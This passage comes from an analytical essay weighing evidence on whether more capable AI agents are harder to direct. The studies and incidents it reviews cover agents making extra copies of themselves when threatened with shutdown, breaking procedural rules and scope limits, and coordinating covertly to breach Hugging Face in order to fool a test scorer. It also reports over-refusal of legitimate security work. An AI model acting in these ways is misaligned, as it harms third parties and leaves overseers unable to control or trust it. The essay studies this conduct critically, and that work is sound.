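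The claim that reasoning makes agents safer is also weaker than it looks. Under load, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in eight runs when it reasoned step by step first, and in ten when it didn't. In the shutdown task, it made too many in seven runs with reasoning and only four without. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless give the version without reasoning the worse risk score, 0.85 against 0.70. Their score multiplies the share of runs with any copying by the average of the overuse rate and a measure of the number of copies that can't exceed 1. For the version without reasoning, that gives at most

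1 × (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.70,

so the two scores may have been swapped. If the run counts are correct, reasoning made this model more likely to overuse copies when its service was under threat.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the same laboratory, describes a similar test. It also gives agents realistic jobs without asking them to copy themselves, so any decision to copy has to come from the agent. Because the two works share a laboratory and a design, they don't independently confirm each other. The models in the table are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

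#### What kind of hostility this would be

These results can all be explained without ill will. In the shutdown task, the operator wanted to free computing power for other purposes, but the agent used more of it to keep its own service running. Their goals conflicted because of the task that people had assigned to the agent. If the cluster also ran a hospital's appointment system, the extra copies could slow or stop it, and patients would suffer even though the agent had no aim that concerned them.

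Copies can also act together without being told to. SecurityWeek describes tests in which agents built on identical models tended to make identical decisions when they received the same prompt. In a simulated market, agents began to agree on minimum prices within a few rounds of contact, and kept matching prices after they could no longer communicate. An owner who runs a thousand copies of one agent therefore can't count on some of them to behave differently and expose a shared fault.

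#### Whether models favour their own copies

To test whether a model favors copies for their own sake, researchers have to remove the task that copies would help with. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) gave five public models a proposal to create an extra copy of a deployment (a model running in a particular setting) when other systems already did all the work. The models approved copies of their own deployment in 15% of responses and copies of an unrelated one in almost none.

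This is some evidence that the models prefer their own kind, but they showed no general preference for being replaced by a copy of themselves. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting each model down and giving its work to a substitute, the models approved an identical substitute 47% of the time and an unrelated one 58% of the time.

Hao and Ho then trained the models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. One version was taught that "I" meant its weights, wherever they ran. It then approved an identical substitute 74% of the time and an unrelated one 18% of the time. It had become more likely to accept losing one machine as long as another copy remained, as Bostrom suggested of agents with exact duplicates.

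Its approval of needless copies of itself rose from 15% to 53%. But its approval of needless copies of unrelated systems also rose, from almost none to 29%, which suggests that much of the change was that it became more willing to approve copying in general. The gap between the two approval rates widened only from 15 to 24 percentage points.

When the retrained models had control over a successor, they also tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. A company could therefore influence what its models pass on through seemingly harmless statements about what they are. The copying results come from choices in written scenarios, though, and a model that approves a copy there might not make one if it could. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models, told they would be replaced, did sometimes try to copy their weights to another server.

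## Tests of whether more capable AI systems are harder to direct

When a company replaces an AI model with a more capable one, it has usually changed the training as well. If the new model follows orders less often, either change could be the cause. A fair test of Wiener's view that intelligence works against obedience would therefore compare models that differ in capability but not in training. It would set tasks in which a model can succeed while disobeying, so that success isn't mistaken for obedience. It would also count harmful disobedience, such as a clerk emptying the safe, separately from harmless disobedience, such as a clerk using the wrong colour of ink. The studies below each meet some of these conditions.

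### Small orders attached to hard problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The researchers gave 23 public models 420 maths problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions. Each problem came with one, two or three extra instructions, such as to use no commas, answer in Chinese or finish with a set phrase. A short program checked whether the model had followed them.

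Fu and colleagues found that the best-performing model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions attached to a problem only 50.71% of the time. The models followed instructions less often on harder problems and after longer chains of reasoning. The researchers conclude that models often become less controllable as they become more intelligent.

Their results for the 23 models don't fit that conclusion very well. Models that solved more problems also tended to obey more orders, with a correlation of about 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Qwen3-14B solved 71% of the problems when they came without extra orders, close to the best score. The least obedient model followed its orders 8% of the time and solved 44%.

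The better evidence for a trade-off comes from an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained the same models further on maths, in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Further training | Obeyed all orders | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Worked solutions | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards for right answers | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
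| Rewards for right answers, plus a small bonus for format | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Two of these methods halved the model's obedience while greatly improving its maths. The last row shows that this loss was largely avoidable. The bonus restored most of the lost obedience, even though it rewarded the model only for marking off its reasoning from its answer, not for following instructions about commas or Chinese. The maths score remained almost twice what it had been at the start.

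For the other three models in this experiment, obedience fell by at most about two percentage points, or nine problems out of 420. Differences that small could be due to chance, so the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from one model.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the orders at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed them 59% of the time, up from 44%, but its share of right answers fell from 70% to 64%. This suggests that much of the disobedience was closer to forgetting than to refusal.

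### Reasoning before answering

Another way to hold training constant is to test one model twice. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models simple orders, such as to write at least 400 words, and compared their answers with and without an instruction to reason step by step first. Of 14 models, 13 followed the orders less well after reasoning. The table gives the percentage of orders that some of them followed:

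| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 70.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 |

Reasoning lowered obedience in every row, but the larger Llama models were more obedient than the smaller ones when they answered directly. Even after reasoning, the largest model followed more orders than any of the others did without reasoning. The models come from three different releases, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate size, but it gives no sign that larger models are harder to direct.

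Reasoning also lowered some models' scores more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7. But on a harder set of orders that depended on one another, the newer model lost 2.8 points and the older one 1.5.

Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to find out what reasoning changed. Reasoning helped models meet exact formatting requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and overlooked a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke the rules, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed to contain no English.

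Li and colleagues found that a review step could also reverse the drop in score caused by reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6 without reasoning, 57.7 with it, and 74.3 when it also reviewed its reasoning and draft answer. The same method made the smallest Llama model worse. So a more capable model may be easier to direct in one respect, because it can check its work against its instructions.

Instructions about a model's reasoning seem especially hard to enforce. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested several public models on instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning, and found that fewer than 25% of the reasoning chains complied. This could matter for supervision, since telling a model to keep its reasoning short or in English does little to help a supervisor follow it if the model usually doesn't comply.

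### Disobedience that still gets the job done

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examined records of AI agents handling simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect result in 58 runs, for example by cancelling the right flights and recording the refunds. In 48 of those runs (83%), it broke at least one rule of procedure.

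The agent's most common fault by far was writing to the customer and using a software tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11 instances, it did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator. It correctly stated that $248 and $259 add up to $507, so the customer lost nothing.

The calculator rule still has a purpose, because the agent will eventually add something up wrongly and a company can't predict which sum it will be. Sharma and colleagues say that developers lack clear ways to tell an agent which instructions are compulsory and which are only advice. A company that made this distinction clear could ignore a chatty message and still treat a missing identity check as serious.

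An AI model did the marking, which could have introduced errors. People checked 13 of the faults it flagged for one category of rule and agreed with all of them. The word "willful" in the title goes further than the evidence, because a record of broken rules doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the rules or deliberately ignored them.

### Whether larger models resist correction

A machine that opposes any change to its goals would be much harder to direct than one that forgets an instruction. Bostrom's argument implies that a machine would oppose such changes, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal if somebody replaces that goal.

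*Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' stated preferences to test whether larger models are more opposed to changes in their values. The researchers estimated how much a model valued each of a large set of outcomes, then described futures in which one of its preferences had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank a future lower the more strongly they held the reversed preference, which in effect means they were less willing to give up their deeper values.

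The result fits Bostrom's prediction, but the paper notes that it doesn't show models actively resisting changes. The models only compared descriptions. It is also hard to say how bad such a preference would be. If a model strongly prefers saving a stranger's life to winning a game, most people would be glad if it gave a very low rank to a future in which it had come to prefer the game. They would be less glad if its values were bad and it ranked a future without those values just as low.

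In the same study, larger models were more averse to gaining power through coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. The researchers also changed a model's stated values by ordinary training. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the views of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, this model was fairly small and had no means of interfering with the training.

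### Erratic or opposed

A capable system could also be hard to direct because it is unpredictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

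Suppose a robot that places boxes on a mark puts them 6 cm too far to the right on average, with a typical scatter of 2 cm. Its error is 36 + 4 = 40, and its incoherence is 4/40, or 10%. Engineers then reduce the average miss to 1 cm without changing the scatter. The error falls to 1 + 4 = 5, but the incoherence rises to 80% because random mistakes now make up most of the remaining error.

Hägele and colleagues asked each model the same questions at least 30 times. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter answers to the same question, which were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

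Among the Qwen3 models, which share a design, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An erratic system isn't hostile in any of the senses used here, but it can still do harm and need a lot of supervision. Its owner can reduce erratic errors by averaging several answers. Averaging ten cuts the variance to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is the consistent part of the error. This method works for forecasts but not for actions that can't be repeated, such as demolishing a wall.

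This prediction applies mainly to systems whose training rewards what people actually want. The tasks in the study had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is wrong, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. Russell's coffee robot has such an objective, and more practice would make it disable its off switch more reliably.

### Unrequested actions in security tests

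Tests that use orders about commas and calculators can't show whether an AI system would do serious harm unasked. The best evidence on this comes from tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counts a model as cheating if it does something forbidden or outside the scope of a test in order to succeed. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

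A more serious case followed in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

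| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others. The two models also come from different companies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from ability and how much from training.

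AISI says the agents acted this way to complete their task. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The prompt included no specific instruction to leave real people alone, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models with this kind of training. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

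If they did understand, this is hostility from a conflict of goals or indifference, much like the coffee robot's. The volunteer mattered to the agent only as an obstacle to solving the exercise.

#### Astra and Sol

On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in a simulation, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

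These figures look like strong evidence that the more capable model is harder to direct. But a model completes an attack only if it attempts one and then succeeds, so the rate of completed attacks is

share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, while Sol solved 14%. If those rates also applied to AISI's simulation, and both models attempted an attack in 45% of runs, Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in about 28%. Greater skill could then explain nearly all of the difference, even if both models overstepped equally often.

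Astra solved 30% of Irregular's medium-difficulty challenges and Sol solved 15%. If those success rates held in AISI's simulation, Sol would have to attempt an attack in 42% of runs and Astra in 97% to produce AISI's figures, which would make Astra more than twice as inclined to attack. Irregular's challenges differ from AISI's simulation, so neither calculation is strong evidence. But they show that we can't tell from completed attacks alone whether a model has become less willing to follow its orders.

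The distinction matters less to a victim because, whichever explanation is right, an owner who gives Astra and Sol the same task under the same conditions should expect Astra to complete more attacks.

### OpenAI's contrary results

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that, in the company's own tests, the newer model, Astra, was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, presents OpenAI's figures alongside AISI's. In one comparison, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

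OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, or about one per 740. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of Astra's flagged actions were still alarming. For example, it used a password-like credential to read private workplace messages and changed a script to get around a safeguard. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

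OpenAI has a commercial interest in these results, and it says that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from them. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would in use. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, which would make them look more obedient than they are. In AISI's simulation, the same awareness could make models look less obedient than they are, because a model that recognises the simulation may treat an attack as harmless.

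Both sets of results could be correct, because they cover very different tasks. A model can finish most coding tasks without breaking any rule, while AISI tested a setting where an attack was possible and the usual filters were off. The self-copying tests by Zhang and colleagues showed a similar contrast between tasks. Astra may keep to its limits better than Sol in ordinary work and still do more damage in the unusual cases where it ignores them.

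A lower rate of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee less misbehaviour in total. By OpenAI's count, Astra is flagged a little under half as often as Sol. If people found Astra more useful and gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks, the number of serious incidents would rise.

### Capability or training

How these systems were trained explains how often they depart from orders better than how capable they are. Models of similar ability differ widely in which orders they break. Sharma and colleagues found that the three models they tested completed between 37.5% and 41.4% of the customer service tasks. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke orders 449 times by writing to the customer while using a tool, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times, and OpenAI's o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without checking who they were, which it did seven times.

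The maths models show the same pattern. Among those with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B followed its instructions 44% of the time and solved 73% of the problems, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B followed its instructions only 15% of the time and solved 65%. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, followed its instructions nearly twice as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B but solved far fewer problems.

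Training and capability are partly linked, however, because developers often make models more capable by rewarding results. Training that rewards only a correct answer or a completed task gives a model no practice in stopping at a limit. If developers rely more on such training, obedience could fall as capability rises, even though greater capability doesn't require less obedience. Fu and colleagues' format bonus suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss if they accept somewhat lower performance.

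Capability matters more for the consequences of disobedience. A model that can't write working attack code may ignore its limits every day without hurting anyone, but the same inclination would become dangerous if the model were trained further in hacking. Greater capability also lets people assign longer tasks, in which models' errors become more erratic. To keep the expected harm constant, developers would therefore have to make models depart from orders less often as they become more capable. If a typical failure became ten times as harmful, a model would have to fail a tenth as often. In OpenAI's figures for Astra, the rate of serious flags fell by about half.

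## What has happened as more capable systems came into use

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions during a test and broke into a real company's systems. On 16 July the company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

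### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents assigned one of these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages for the others.

Two staff members of METR and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached private database records and code before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

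OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 3.5% took part. The share was 58% among agents that used the message board, and more than 90% among the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on it. Agents may readily follow other agents, or the board may simply have attracted agents that were already trying to cheat.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had found its answer in a forbidden way. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool it. METR used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined. An attacker could have several reasons, and these were the most common:

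| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |

Getting information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents could have just submitted the answers to their tasks. They had worked out how to produce those answers within hours of setting up the board, and OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool.

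### Which kind of hostility it was

METR's account contains no evidence of ill will. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). One attacker obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to do either because of the ethical risk. An agent that wanted to hurt the company would probably have used the key.

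The agents' goal conflicted with OpenAI's, since they were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI wanted an honest measurement. They were closer to indifferent toward Hugging Face. They had nothing to gain from its losses, and would have had no reason to attack it if they had expected to find the same information elsewhere.

The agents did show some concern, though. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, although Fortune had written in July that the models may not even have thought of their work as cheating. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, because it considered this manipulative. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One attacker reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found no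 agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

The case is also relevant to the argument that machines will try to stay in operation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One hesitated because it still had a large budget for its task, but the others persuaded it. This fits Bostrom's view that survival matters to such an agent only as a means to its goals, but his argument doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own chances to help others pass. An OpenAI researcher suggested that it may be because the company had trained agents to work together in some situations.

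### How far written reasoning reveals a motive

METR based its conclusions about motive largely on what the agents wrote while they worked. This reasoning shows what a model considered, but it may leave out what determined the model's choice. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did something.

There are some grounds for believing these agents. They wrote openly about cheating and falsifying their records, and they seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise it. Their conduct also fits the motive. One of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no link between its computers and the test, although that organiser's run ended soon afterwards.

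The labels are less reliable. METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and didn't have time to check the labels in detail. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the motives look more innocent than they were. About 7% of the records also contained commands or results that agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. Even with perfect labels, a result of 60 in 100 could reflect a true share between 50% and 70%. All 100 agents joined at the busiest time, so earlier attackers may have had different reasons.

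Researchers could get better evidence by telling some agents exactly how the scorer worked, giving others tasks they could solve honestly, and seeing which of them still attacked. METR couldn't try this on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. In OpenAI's later test, Sol often went beyond its authorised target, but the tasks were difficult or impossible, Fast Company Middle East reports. If Sol overstepped much less often on tasks it could solve, that would support the view that the agents attacked because their tasks were impossible.

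Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that large models naturally write less about their work in plain language as they grow more capable, and that the company needs ways to make them write more. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. The company still wants ways to check models that don't depend only on reading what they write. If supervisors can learn less from each page of reasoning, supervision will take more work, making the model less useful.

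### What the attack does not settle

The attack isn't good evidence that greater intelligence makes machines hostile. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly capable but comparable in scale to Sol. METR mentions that the model was also highly persistent, which helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when a task is impossible. The 95% share doesn't show that this model was more inclined to attack than Sol, because that share also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

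People also made the attack easier. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Based on its own later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. METR didn't examine this claim or how the behaviour arose in training. A full inquiry would have to establish whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour, and METR thinks the inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

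Nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unnoticed. Hugging Face detected this one, but OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Companies also have reasons not to disclose such incidents. METR's investigators admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

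The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to whether machines are becoming more hostile. If companies gave agents three times as much work and caught twice as large a share of the incidents, there would be six times as many reports even if the agents behaved as before.

### Releases that OpenAI withheld or restricted

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the clearest case so far of an advanced system providing no value to customers, however good it was at their work, because its maker couldn't direct it well enough.

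Customers got an improved Astra at most seven weeks later than planned. OpenAI lists 29 September as the release date of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra for a fifth of the price. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after it gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Romanian site Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) notes.

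OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI evidently considered the new model safe enough to sell, but that decision isn't independent evidence that the model stays within its limits. The company also rated it high risk for its ability to help improve AI systems (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

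No one can say whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did more good than harm, because customers never used it and there are no figures for the work it would have done or the damage it would have caused. The most worrying models may therefore be missing from the record of ordinary use, which would make advanced systems look easier to direct than they are.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated as critical for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed it for further tests and then limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Everyone else can use a version that refuses advanced tasks such as discovering ways to exploit a flaw.

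The shelved release supports Wiener's argument in a way that this restriction on GPT-6 Astra doesn't. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it might exceed its orders. A major reason to limit GPT-6 Astra was that it might carry out a criminal's orders very well, much like Čapek's soldier Robots, so a perfectly obedient model with the same skills would need a similar restriction.

#### The cost to honest users

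An AI company can't always tell a criminal from someone defending a network, so its filters also block legitimate work. In August, many defenders had a high rate of requests refused by the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Suppose a security firm has 1,000 legitimate tasks. An older model attempts them all and completes 60%, or 600. A newer model wrongly refuses 400 and completes 90% of the remaining 600, or 540. The newer model is therefore less useful to this firm, even though it is more capable.

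OpenAI varies the restrictions on its models according to the user. It offers approved defenders two levels of access through its Daybreak programme, one to general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work and the other to models trained for security research. GPT-6.2 came with additional filters on security requests, and OpenAI says it is working to extend Daybreak to more vetted specialists, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

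Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available mainly to organisations that Anthropic has verified (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The two cost the same, so the difference in what a security researcher can do with them comes from the safeguards rather than from intelligence or price.

Better filters can recover some of the lost usefulness. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the version before it. In the example, the same improvement would cut wrongful refusals from 40% to 18%, and the newer model would complete 738 tasks, well above the older model's total.

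### What customers paid

Sales of these systems rose steeply as they became more capable, which suggests that greater intelligence did not make them much less useful to buyers. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

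Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year, or roughly triple them in three months. The French site Clubic, which reported his remarks in May, noted that Anthropic had planned for only tenfold annual growth.

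None of these figures comes from audited accounts. The jump in OpenAI's revenue from $40 billion to $70 billion in about seven weeks is especially doubtful, since the two figures may not measure the same thing. But the overall rise is too large for moderate errors to reverse. It also continued through a summer in which both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Growing sales don't prove that customers valued the extra intelligence. OpenAI cut the price of Astra by 20% when it released GPT-6.2, and a price cut can attract buyers even if a model is no better. Advertising and fear of falling behind a competitor can also increase sales. Likewise, if most customers choose GPT-6.2 Sol over GPT-6.2 Astra, that doesn't prove they are avoiding a model that is harder to direct. Sol costs a quarter as much per token and came within half a point of Astra on one coding test, so they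 may be choosing it to save money.

Revenue also doesn't measure harm to people who aren't customers, which the earlier calculation of usefulness included. Hugging Face suffered much of the harm from the July attack, and that harm doesn't appear in OpenAI's revenue.

### What users gained

Businesses are using AI more, but many still report no effect on their profits. In the United States, the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

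That share could have stayed flat even while total gains grew, because a firm counts once whether AI raises its profit by 0.1% or by 20%. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers. Still, if more intelligent agents were quickly making most large companies richer, the share should have risen.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software (described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

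The gap doesn't have to come from AI systems that ignore their orders. Writing code is only part of producing software, since people also have to decide what to build, check it and fix what goes wrong. Suppose writing code takes up a share *f* of the work on a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

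1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.8).

If *f* is 36%, the result is 1.3, which matches the increase that Demirer and colleagues found. In that case, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, and a more intelligent system would add little unless it also took over some of the deciding and checking. People would then have to trust it with more of the work they now do to keep it under control.

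These figures are averages over many systems and users, so they don't show whether a more intelligent model is more useful than a less intelligent one. To find out, a company could give some teams an older model and similar teams a newer one for the same work. It would then need to count what each team released, what broke, and how many hours people spent checking the work.
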